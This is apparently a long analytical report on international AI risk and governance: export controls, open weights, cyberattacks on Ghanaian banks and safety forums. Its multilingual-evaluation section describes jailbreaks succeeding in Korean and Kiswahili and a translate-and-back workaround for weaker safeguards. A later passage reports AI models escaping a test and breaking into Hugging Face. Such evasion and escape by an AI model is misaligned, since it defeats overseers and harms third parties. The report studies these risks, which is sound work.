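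Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order is good evidence that a government can take a closed model away from the whole world within hours, but poor evidence that doing so keeps a capability from spreading. The models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considers comparable to Fable, stayed on sale throughout. Attackers could use other models, while some defenders lost their best tool. If the order made the world safer, it probably did so through the conditions Anthropic accepted in return for ending it.

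### How Europe reacted

The European Commission responded that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that leaders at the G7 summit in Évian that week discussed a way for "trusted partners" to keep access. At the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron warned in front of Trump and the heads of AI companies that a supplier whose government could switch it off overnight would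 lose customers' trust and damage its own business.

Many Europeans had the same fear. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treats the shutdown as the moment the threat of an American "kill switch" became real. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without models that had such weak safeguards. AI Frontiers replies that defenders need access to the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do. It also judges that the short-term damage was small because European governments had not yet deeply integrated American models into public services.

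Companies that wanted protection from another shutdown could download a Chinese model and run it on their own computers. This was also cheap. 张颖 reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% after moving to DeepSeek-V3. But not all European companies rushed to leave American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses arguing that buying only local technology would be inefficient, and Semafor found that people expected European countries to be reluctant to embrace Chinese models. The economist Alicia García Herrero thinks Chinese open models are more attractive to Europe than ever, but insists that Europe cannot rely on them.

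Figures from OpenRouter suggest that price did more than the June order to move American companies to Chinese models. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models had 4.5% of OpenRouter's traffic in the first half of 2025. In every week from 8 February 2026, American companies on the platform sent them more than 30% of their tokens, with a peak of 46% by early July. This surge began four months before the order, and Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones.

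By mid-July the Chinese share had reached 58%, according to Fortune (2026). The shutdown may have contributed to this further rise, but Z.AI's popular GLM-5.2 had also just come out. Fortune also reported that Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter in the week of the order.

### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a news report on AsiaOne, reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases, and offers simplified licensing for other open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register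 exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American order had stopped foreigners from using a closed model online. China's draft would instead control the transfer of the technology itself. Foreign customers could still pay for a Chinese service online, but they might not be able to get their own copy of a restricted model, and without one they would have no protection from a shutdown.

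The open-source exemption protects only models that are already public, so it does not guarantee that a company can publish its next one. If a new model contains a listed technology, its developer would apparently need the simplified licence before releasing the weights. This would give the government a chance to stop a dangerous release.

The Decoder concluded that an earlier Chinese proposal to keep the most sensitive models at home could one day lock out companies that rely on cheap Chinese technology. This is true of future models, but a company could keep using any model it had already downloaded. It would miss later improvements while its American competitors' models got better.

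The world would still have strong open-weight models if China banned new releases. Because Amazon's Ergo would have remained available, even a complete and successful ban in early December would have given defenders only about three extra months.

### Why Beijing has allowed open weights

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights at any time. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, and lists what China gains from releasing such models. Open weights put Chinese technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent to start-ups, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They let others run models that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve. They also undercut American companies' high prices, and Chinese leaders may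 enjoy seeing this after years of chip controls.

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise to keep models open. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster thinks the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

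Webster doubts the common suggestion that Beijing will change its mind about open models when dissidents can use them against the Communist Party. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to pass several identity checks on closely monitored platforms, with or without AI. Developers also train some political censorship into the weights, and the hardware to run the best models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars.

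He finds it much more plausible that officials would act if open models became a serious cyber threat to China itself. In July the British and American governments found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier at hacking. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher whom Shen (2026) interviewed, similarly expects China to reconsider when open-weight models approach Mythos's abilities.

MiniMax's M4 may have brought that point closer, because it found serious flaws in software that people in China also use. MiniMax held back M4's weights and DeepSeek published its release policy seven weeks after the commerce ministry's proposal. The companies may have acted on their own judgement, or to show the government that it did not need to intervene. If MiniMax publishes M4's weights and Beijing does not object, Webster's threshold must be higher than M4's abilities.

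### What the controls cost

Of these tools, limits on chips probably cause the largest delay, because developers need chips to train very large models. The drawback grows slowly as Chinese companies move to Huawei. Once that move is complete, the United States can no longer demand better safety by threatening to withhold chips. Trager and colleagues' certification plan relies on this kind of threat, which has little effect on a country that has already lost access.

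The trade-off is almost reversed when a government withdraws a finished model. The June order gained very little time, but it showed every foreign government that its access depended on a decision in Washington. A customer that responds by switching from a closed American model to downloaded Chinese weights is also no longer subject to the American developer's monitoring and account bans, so a control meant to reduce misuse could increase the amount of AI that runs without safeguards.

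Preventing distillation has fewer drawbacks, since American companies can do much of it themselves without cutting off honest customers. Controls on open weights are the most direct way to limit misuse, but only the government of the country where the developer works can impose them effectively, and the developers of the strongest open-weight models are usually in China.

These restrictions can also make safety cooperation harder by encouraging secrecy. A company that trained a model on smuggled chips, or on answers it collected from a competitor's model against that company's rules, has good reason to hide its training data and the amount of computing it used, which outside evaluators need to know. American developers also have more reason to withhold safety research that might help a rival.

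But the effect on cooperation may be modest. China and the United States were rivals in AI before the recent controls, and Chinese regulators were still willing to discuss distillation in Chengdu. If the American government lifted every restriction, it would shorten the lag and might get no safety commitments in return.

### How to tell which effect is larger

Chinese developers differ in how much they depend on chips rented abroad, so researchers could compare them to estimate the new chip rule's effect. They could measure each developer's lag on a fixed scale before and after 17 February 2027. If the lag grew mainly for companies that had relied on overseas data centres, the rule probably caused it. If it grew equally for all developers, faster progress in the United States would be a better explanation. Researchers would also need to measure hacking and biology separately.

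Researchers could test whether the June order pushed customers towards China by comparing European companies with American ones. Both saw the same prices and lost the same models, but European companies had more reason to fear another shutdown. If that fear mattered, their use of Chinese models should have risen faster than American companies' use after 12 June. OpenRouter's figures for American companies are not enough to test this, and they exclude companies that run downloaded weights on their own computers, as a company worried about a kill switch would. Surveys of companies and records from European cloud providers would fill part of that gap, and Huawei's sales outside China would show whether other countries were also moving away from American chips.

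To weigh months of lag against market share, governments would need to know how many serious flaws defenders repair in each extra month, and how much more often people misuse a downloaded model than a monitored one. The first number matters most for deciding whether to keep a control, since a longer lag helps only if defenders use the extra time.

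## Do countries without advanced AI face less risk from it?

Most countries have no frontier developer, and many have few people who could repair systems in the time a lag gives them. According to the harm claim, these countries should still be fairly safe, because the damage will fall mainly on places with advanced capability.

A recent disruption at Ghanaian banks gives reason to doubt that countries without advanced AI face less risk from it. On 27 November 2026, customers of four banks reported trouble with mobile banking and with USSD, the text menus that let people bank on a simple phone. *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, describes disruption that lasted several days. The central bank cut the daily limits on transactions from bank accounts and mobile money wallets. Its governor spoke of "agent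 swarm" attacks, in which many AI agents work together, but the central bank did not confirm that the attackers had used AI.

Some institutions counted more than 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in a single day, according to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The central bank said the attackers had not compromised customers' deposits.

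Ghana's losses from cyber incidents had already risen sharply. The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026) gives official figures of 4,604 incidents and 22.5 million cedis in losses for 2025, and 4,938 incidents and 209.7 million cedis in losses for the first nine months of 2026. The average loss per incident rose almost ninefold, from about 4,900 cedis to 42,500. A few very large thefts could explain that increase, so the figures don't prove that AI made attackers more effective.

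### What counts as severe harm?

Ghana's losses were serious for the people and banks involved, but they were less than 0.02% of the country's GDP. Ireri and colleagues set the threshold for severe harm in a single country much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses of 5% of GDP.

Ireri and colleagues based the number of deaths they count as severe on recent atrocities in Africa. At least 3,000 people died in the five months after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election. In Baga, Nigeria, Boko Haram reportedly killed between 150 and 2,000 people within five days. Because deaths on that scale are catastrophic when they happen so quickly, the researchers also count hundreds of deaths within weeks as severe.

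The economic threshold for severe harm rises with the size of a country's economy, from about $41 million in São Tomé and Príncipe to $6.5 billion in Kenya and $180 billion in the United Kingdom. Anthropic and OpenAI have used a single threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, which few African economies could reach because most produce less than that in a year. But a relative threshold is a poor guide to where the most money is at stake, since a $150 billion loss in the United Kingdom would not count as severe. Ireri and colleagues scale the threshold for economic losses but not the one for deaths, which makes sense if a life counts equally everywhere.

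A disaster must pass two further tests before they call it a severe AI risk. One is *amplification*, which means the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. The other is *suddenness*, which excludes slow harms such as a thousand deaths spread over a decade. Governments can adapt to slow harms, and researchers need different methods to study them.

In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, put the cost at about 2.4% of GDP. The attack was sudden, but its cost was only half the economic threshold. It also fails the amplification test because it took place before ChatGPT. Still, it shows how close ordinary criminals could come to causing severe harm in a small economy,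 even without modern AI.

The amplification test may be too strict. Ireri and colleagues borrow it from the law, where the test is whether the harm was more likely than not due to a particular cause. Suppose a region has a 10% chance of a massacre each year, and AI raises it to 15%. Massacres would become 50% more common, but AI would be responsible for only a third of them, so none would pass the test. A massacre could pass only if AI more than doubled the chance of one. The test directs scarce money to the largest effects, but it would miss many smaller ones.

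### How AI could turn local tension into mass violence

People can be at risk from AI without ever using it. One danger that Ireri and colleagues describe is AI-written incitement in places with armed conflict and poor internet access. It could unfold in five steps:

1. An armed group asks a model for messages that blame one ethnic group for another's troubles, using the names and grievances of a particular district.
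2. The model writes hundreds of versions, far more than the group's few propagandists could.
3. Most residents are offline, but radio presenters, text messages and conversations carry the rumours to them.
4. Few people can check whether a reported murder really happened, and the police are too weak or too distrusted to keep order.
5. Killing starts within days and spreads before the government can respond.

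The model is the hazard, the radio and text messages create exposure, and the lack of fact-checkers and trusted police is the vulnerability. If hundreds of people died within weeks, the harm would meet the tests of scale and suddenness.

Myanmar offers a precedent for this worry. Internet access there rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% by 2020. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) says that people used the new platforms to spread hate speech and disinformation, which worsened ethnic violence.

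The hardest thing to show about AI-written propaganda is that it would amplify the risk of a massacre. Radio presenters in Rwanda incited genocide in 1994 without AI, so a shortage of propaganda may not be what usually prevents massacres. Models also write less well in languages with little training data, which makes them less useful to propagandists working in those languages. AI would matter most where a group had a motive and an audience but lacked skilled writers.

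Evaluators could test this by giving people a realistic task in a local language, letting only some of them use a model, and asking local experts to judge how dangerous the results were. An English-language test would miss the weaker safeguards in the local language, and a test that assumed everyone read the messages on a screen would miss the people who heard them on the radio.

### Why a safety test may not carry over

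The incitement example illustrates a general problem with safety evaluations. Researchers who study technology and society call it a "framing trap" when a test covers a model's answers but leaves out the people and institutions that will use them. A "portability trap" occurs when people assume that a tool that worked in one place will work in another.

Ireri and colleagues apply both ideas to health care. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, below the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Only 40% of the region's health facilities have reliable electricity.

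The same model could be more dangerous in one place than in another, depending on how many of its mistakes people catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous advice in one consultation out of 500. If doctors in a well-staffed hospital catch 95% of these mistakes, one patient in 10,000 receives the bad advice. If staff in an overcrowded clinic catch half of them, one patient in 1,000 receives it, which is ten times the risk.

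Most such mistakes would harm one patient at a time and would never meet the threshold for severe harm, but mistakes during an epidemic could. If 1,000 clinics relied on one model and it gave wrong advice about a new disease, they would all make the same mistake in the same week. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year. Only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries, so the model might well have been trained on little data about the disease.

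However, a model that fails a test in London could still be worth using in a village clinic that has no doctor. Ireri and colleagues define risk as the chance of an outcome worse than the status quo, so a fair evaluation would compare the model with the care patients would otherwise get.

### Do safeguards work equally well in every language?

*All Languages Matter* (2023) tested widely used models in ten languages and found that they were significantly less safe in other languages than in English. A simple change to the prompt reduced ChatGPT's unsafe answers in those languages by 42%, so developers could have fixed part of the problem with little effort.

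*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from nine jurisdictions. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The English set contained 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking*, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, another model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked the judgments.

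An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone cause harm. One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and the other 73.7%. Results in every other language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English.

The gap was larger for jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. The Korean testers found 127 cases in which a jailbreak worked in only one of the two languages, and in 98 of them that language was Korean. In Kiswahili, a model sometimes said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

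Japan and South Korea are rich countries with AI industries of their own, so poverty doesn't explain this pattern. English was not always the safest language either, since both models did worse on privacy in English than in the best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points. How much safety training a model received in a language probably matters more than where that language's speakers live.

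The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few people to check the answers in each language. The models were also old by the time the results appeared. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and finds only one later joint exercise, on AI agents in July 2025.

A smaller test suggests that the gap persists in languages the institutes did not cover. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports the responses of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%). At that rate, the chance of no unsafe answers to the 75 English requests would have been less than one in a thousand.

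These results are less reliable because a machine translated the requests and another small model judged the answers. In the institutes' exercise, the automatic judge's labels differed from people's on 15% of answers in Telugu and almost 19% in Japanese. An answer labeled unsafe may also be too garbled to help a criminal.

Weak safeguards in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. A criminal in London can translate a request into Bengali and translate the answer back. This workaround matters most for closed models, because anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals. But these two tests covered only open-weight models, so they show little about how today's leading closed models would respond.

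### Would a misaligned model behave differently in Africa?

A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues consider three possible sources of misalignment and conclude that it probably could not happen in a distinctively African way.

One source of risk is the training method. Training adjusts a model to score well on some measure, and the model may learn to exploit flaws in that measure instead of doing the task. The mathematics of training is the same in every country. Another source is the model's design, which affects what it learns from its training examples. African developers mostly use the same designs as developers elsewhere.

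Training data is a more likely source of difference, because African languages, customs and living conditions are rare in most of it. Ireri and colleagues reply that all human behaviour falls within one broad range. A model that fails in an unfamiliar African setting has failed to apply what it learned to new conditions, and it could fail the same way elsewhere. They therefore expect the failures found in Africa to be universal more often than new in kind.

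This is convincing as a claim about causes, partly because "failing to apply what it learned" covers almost any mistake. It doesn't establish how often the failures happen. If a model ignored an instruction to stop in one out of 1,000 conversations in Yoruba and one out of a million in English, the cause might be the same, but Yoruba speakers would face much greater danger. By testing in African settings, developers could find flaws that would eventually have hurt users elsewhere too.

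### Who can defend themselves?

Defending against AI-enabled attacks requires people who can repair systems and, increasingly, models that can find the flaws. In *(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save*, Ogden (2026) writes that American institutions are at least installing fixes, although some botched repairs have caused outages. He calls the response in low- and middle-income countries "materially indistinguishable from zero".

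Ghana's authorities deserve some credit for how they handled the threat. The New Statesman reports that the country's Cyber Security Authority had issued several warnings in the eight weeks before the attacks. The central bank had a response team working around the clock, and told banks to stay open longer for customers who needed to exceed the new limits. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had put Ghana in the top tier of its 2024 cybersecurity index. But the index mostly measures whether a country has suitable laws, institutions and training, rather than whether each bank can keep intruders out.

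Access to the best models for defence has been even more unequal. The EU got Anthropic's Mythos about two months after the first American organisations, and MiniMax is keeping M4's full hacking abilities for Chinese institutions. If attackers can usually download a comparable model after four to seven months, a two-month wait uses up 29% to 50% of the time defenders have to prepare.

Some countries waited much longer even for ordinary models. According to Mbaya (2026), in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no official access to Anthropic's Claude until September 2026. Many got around the block with a VPN, which hides a user's location. A bank or hospital could hardly build its defences on a service it was not supposed to use, but a criminal would not worry about breaking the rules.

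Early access for a few American organisations still helps other countries if those organisations fix widely used software. But they are unlikely to search for flaws in a Ghanaian bank's own app or in the system that connects Ghana's mobile money companies. Local defenders need a capable model to find those flaws, and the time and skill to use it.

Testing models independently is expensive too. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the hardware to run a large open-weight model costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even second-hand. Renting is cheaper for a short project, and evaluators can save money by using a small model for simple tasks and a large one only for hard tasks.

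### Slower harms to poorer countries

The most capable AI could hurt poorer countries even if nobody attacked them. In December 2024, Abungu and colleagues expected that in five to ten years AI would perform economically valuable tasks at least as well as people do. They describe six dangers of such AI for the Global South: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the loss of local cultures, and misaligned AI that could kill huge numbers of people, possibly everyone.

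Their economic argument is that AI could undercut the cheap labour many poorer countries compete on. Companies in rich countries send call-centre and IT work abroad because wages are lower there. If AI can do that work for less, the companies will bring it home and automate it. Better robots could later do the same to factory work. The poorer countries would earn less from exports, while the profits from AI would go mostly to the countries that built it.

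Rich countries will lose jobs as well, possibly more. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies were exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. But a rich country can tax its AI companies' profits and support people who lose their jobs. When a call centre in Manila closes because of software from California, the Philippine government has no such profits to tax. Cheap AI could also help poorer countries by providing expertise they lack, so the overall effect is uncertain.

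Abungu and colleagues list high trust in technology as one of the Global South's vulnerabilities, because people who trust AI are easier to manipulate with it. Wiaterek and colleagues see the same trust as an advantage. They credit M-PESA, a mobile money service, with transforming Kenya's economy once people trusted it, and want strong safety measures so that AI can earn similar trust. Both could be right, since whether trust helps or harms people depends on whether the system deserves it.

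Economic decline and cultural loss would usually be too slow to meet Ireri and colleagues' suddenness test. Someone who counts only sudden disasters will therefore estimate a much lower risk for poorer countries than someone who also counts a generation of lost growth.

### Why poorer countries might be safer

Countries that use less technology can avoid some of its risks. For example, a clinic that keeps its records on paper cannot lose them to ransomware. People long used this argument to justify giving poorer countries little attention when technology changed. Ogden recalls that nobody worried about how online advertising would affect corner shops in Bolivia.

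He thinks the argument no longer works, especially for finance. Nearly four in five adults worldwide now have a formal financial account, and banks reached many of the poorest of them through digital services because handling cash is expensive. In Ghana, mobile money transactions exceeded 4 trillion cedis in 2025, more than twice the country's annual output. Small lenders also hold accounts at larger banks, so an attacker could use one institution to reach another.

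Rich countries also have more to steal. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking $10 million from a large bank and a 10% chance of taking $20,000 from a small rural lender. On average, an attempt on the bank brings in $100,000 and an attempt on the lender brings in $2,000. If each attempt costs $50,000 in skilled work, only the bank is worth attacking. If each costs $85, as a long simulated attack with a Claude model did in the British institute's July study, both are worth attacking. Attackers still gain more from rich targets, but being poor protects a target much less when attacks are cheap.

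The evidence that countries without advanced AI face less harm from it is stronger for AI systems that escape control. These systems are likely to reach their developer's computers first, and then those of companies connected to it. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in 2026, they broke into Hugging Face, an American company. A country that gives AI agents little access to its power grid and hospitals also has fewer places where an agent's mistake could do serious damage. This protection will shrink as poorer countries adopt more AI.

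Finally, people who are used to unreliable services may cope better when digital ones fail. A shopkeeper who expects power cuts may keep cash and a paper ledger, while a shop in Stockholm may be unable to sell anything without a card terminal. Such habits help with short outages, but much less when a hospital loses power and has no generator.

### Which harms are local, uneven or global?

A harm is local if it falls mainly on one country or region. It is uneven if it reaches many countries but hurts some much more than others, and global if it hurts everyone about equally. The table sorts the main risks into these three groups. The sorting is a judgement, since few of these disasters have happened.

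| Risk | Where the harm falls | What decides who suffers most |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written incitement to violence | Local | Existing conflict, weak policing and few fact-checkers |
| Dictatorship supported by AI | Local | Whether courts, soldiers and officials can still refuse orders |
| Attacks on data centres in a conflict between AI powers | Local | Where the data centres are |
| Cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and utilities | Uneven | Dependence on digital systems, speed of repairs and backups |
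| Loss of export jobs | Uneven | Reliance on work that AI can do, and access to AI profits |
| A pandemic from an engineered pathogen | Uneven | Health care, access to vaccines and the age of the population |
| AI agents spreading across the internet | Uneven | Dependence on digital systems and ability to rebuild them |
| Human extinction | Global | Nothing |

The claim that countries without advanced AI face less harm from it clearly holds only for attacks on data centres. It could also hold for escaped AI agents and some cyberattacks, if rich countries' greater dependence on computers outweighs their better defences. Local violence and dictatorship could happen anywhere, but they depend more on conflict and weak institutions than on how advanced a country's AI is.

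The poorest countries may not always suffer most in a pandemic. The World Health Organization estimated that there were 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, during COVID-19. Middle-income countries had 81% of them, high-income countries 15% and low-income countries 4%, although low-income countries had about 9% of the world's people. Many low-income countries record deaths poorly, so the estimate is uncertain. Their populations are also young, and COVID-19 mostly killed the old. An engineered pathogen that killed children as readily as the elderly would remove that advantage, and these countries' shortage of doctors and vaccines would matter much more.

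If AI caused human extinction, people in countries without data centres would die too. If it caused a collapse that some people survived, it would be harder to predict which countries would suffer most. Farmers who use little fuel or fertiliser might still feed themselves while cities elsewhere ran out of food. But many poor countries import grain, medicine and fuel, and people there could starve if trade stopped, even if no AI system attacked them.

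## Who takes part in AI safety discussion, and should more countries?

Many of the countries that AI could harm have little say in how developers test and release it. Companies choose what to build and which dangers to look for. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, see some models before release, but only because developers let them. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) quotes Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, as saying in February 2026 that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies", a description that would leave out France and Japan.

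### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first international summit on AI safety was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement of shared aims. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) calls such a statement coordination, because governments agree on a goal and then pursue it separately. Collaboration goes further, as when the British and American AI safety institutes tested a model together.

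The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, a United Nations official said that more than 100 countries had joined the international discussions. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, notes criticism of the early summits for how they chose participants and how few poorer countries attended. She lists Brunei, Laos, Myanmar and East Timor among the countries still not taking part in the discussions.

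Between summits, a network of AI safety institutes carries out much of the practical work, including the joint tests in ten languages. It began in November 2024 with ten members, which did not include China or India. Thigo calls Kenya the network's only member from the Global South, which is true if Singapore is not counted as part of the Global South.

Governments also sponsor two scientific reviews. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by about 30 countries. The other review comes from a United Nations panel of 40 experts from every region. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, although the United States voted against it. Both groups summarise evidence and leave policy to governments.

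### New bodies and new promises

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), 12 of the signatories are in Asia and 10 are in Africa, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus. Laos, which Okolo had described as excluded, became a founding member. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no power to test or stop a model. Chatham House thinks China wants WAICO to counterbalance American influence over the rules for AI.

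Finland and Norway made a more specific proposal that September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which carries the names of leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want a new international institution to set standards, help with verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they only ask United Nations members to "explore creating" it.

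Four days later, 26 countries had signed the call, but the United States and China had not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), a Turkish-language report. Without those two, the institution could set standards but would have no right to inspect most of the models the standards were meant for. Britain, France, India, Brazil and Japan were not among the first signatories either. Kazakhstan signed both the call and the WAICO agreement, so countries don't have to treat the two as rival camps.

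President Macron held separate talks in Paris with about 50 participants, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major laboratories. He said the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. France published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting models down. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked means of enforcement.

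### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, which have the strongest models, have also begun to talk directly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a "first AI dialogue" in September 2026, held while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. But officials had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

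After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

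Such a channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack. A quick call from Washington could stop them from retaliating, but only if the company had told Washington first and the Chinese officials believed the call. The channel would not help Ghanaians if the model attacked a hospital in Ghana instead.

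The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

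If Bessent is right, the new agreement is much broader than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer signs one general order and lets the machines choose targets all day.

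| Forum | Who takes part | Who is missing | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU in 2023; more than 100 countries in the wider discussions by 2026 | Most poorer countries, at first | Issue declarations and collect companies' promises |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, mostly rich | China, India and most poorer countries | Test models jointly, with no power over developers |
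| *International AI Safety Report* | Advisers from about 30 countries | Most governments | Summarise evidence |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | The American government's support | Summarise evidence |
| WAICO | 29 countries | The United States and nearly all of Europe | Promote cooperation |
| Finland–Norway call | 26 countries by late September 2026 | The United States and China | Propose an institution that doesn't exist yet |
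| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Everyone else | Exchange views and warn each other about incidents |

None of these forums can stop a company from training or releasing a model. The American government can, as it showed in June 2026, and the Chinese government can stop its own companies. A country that joins one of these forums can therefore try to persuade, but it can't block a model.

### Countries that developers depend on

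One argument for widening the discussion is that some countries outside it already affect how developers build AI. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenge the assumption that countries in the Global South can play only a marginal role in preventing an AI catastrophe. They think India, Singapore, Brazil and some coalitions could do a good deal to prevent one.

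A company could train a dangerous model in a data centre in Singapore, for example, even if its headquarters were on another continent, because a training run doesn't need to be near the company or its users. Singapore's government could then inspect the site or refuse to allow the training. This argument looks stronger now than in 2023, because the American chip rule of November 2026 covers exports to Singapore and Brazil, among other countries, which makes sense only if data centres there matter.

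Abungu and colleagues also point to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. If developers keep hiring large numbers of people in India for this work, the Indian government could set conditions on it, such as letting workers report dangerous behaviour to a regulator. India also has engineers who could fine-tune an open-weight model into a more dangerous one, so its laws on such fine-tuning matter to everyone.

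A country that supplies AI developers has more power over them if they can't easily replace it. A company that dislikes the conditions India sets can hire people elsewhere to compare a model's answers, or have another AI model compare them. A large data centre is much harder to move. The hardest suppliers to replace are in richer places. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's best chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

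Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, so an institution open only to UN members would leave out one of the most important places in the AI supply chain. The supply chain is a good reason to include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Singapore and perhaps India, but not a reason to include countries that developers don't depend on.

### Harms that people elsewhere notice first

One argument for including other countries is that local organisations work where people use AI systems, so they can see risks that laboratory tests miss. Urvashi Aneja, the organiser of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, made this argument. Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the network at the New Delhi summit.

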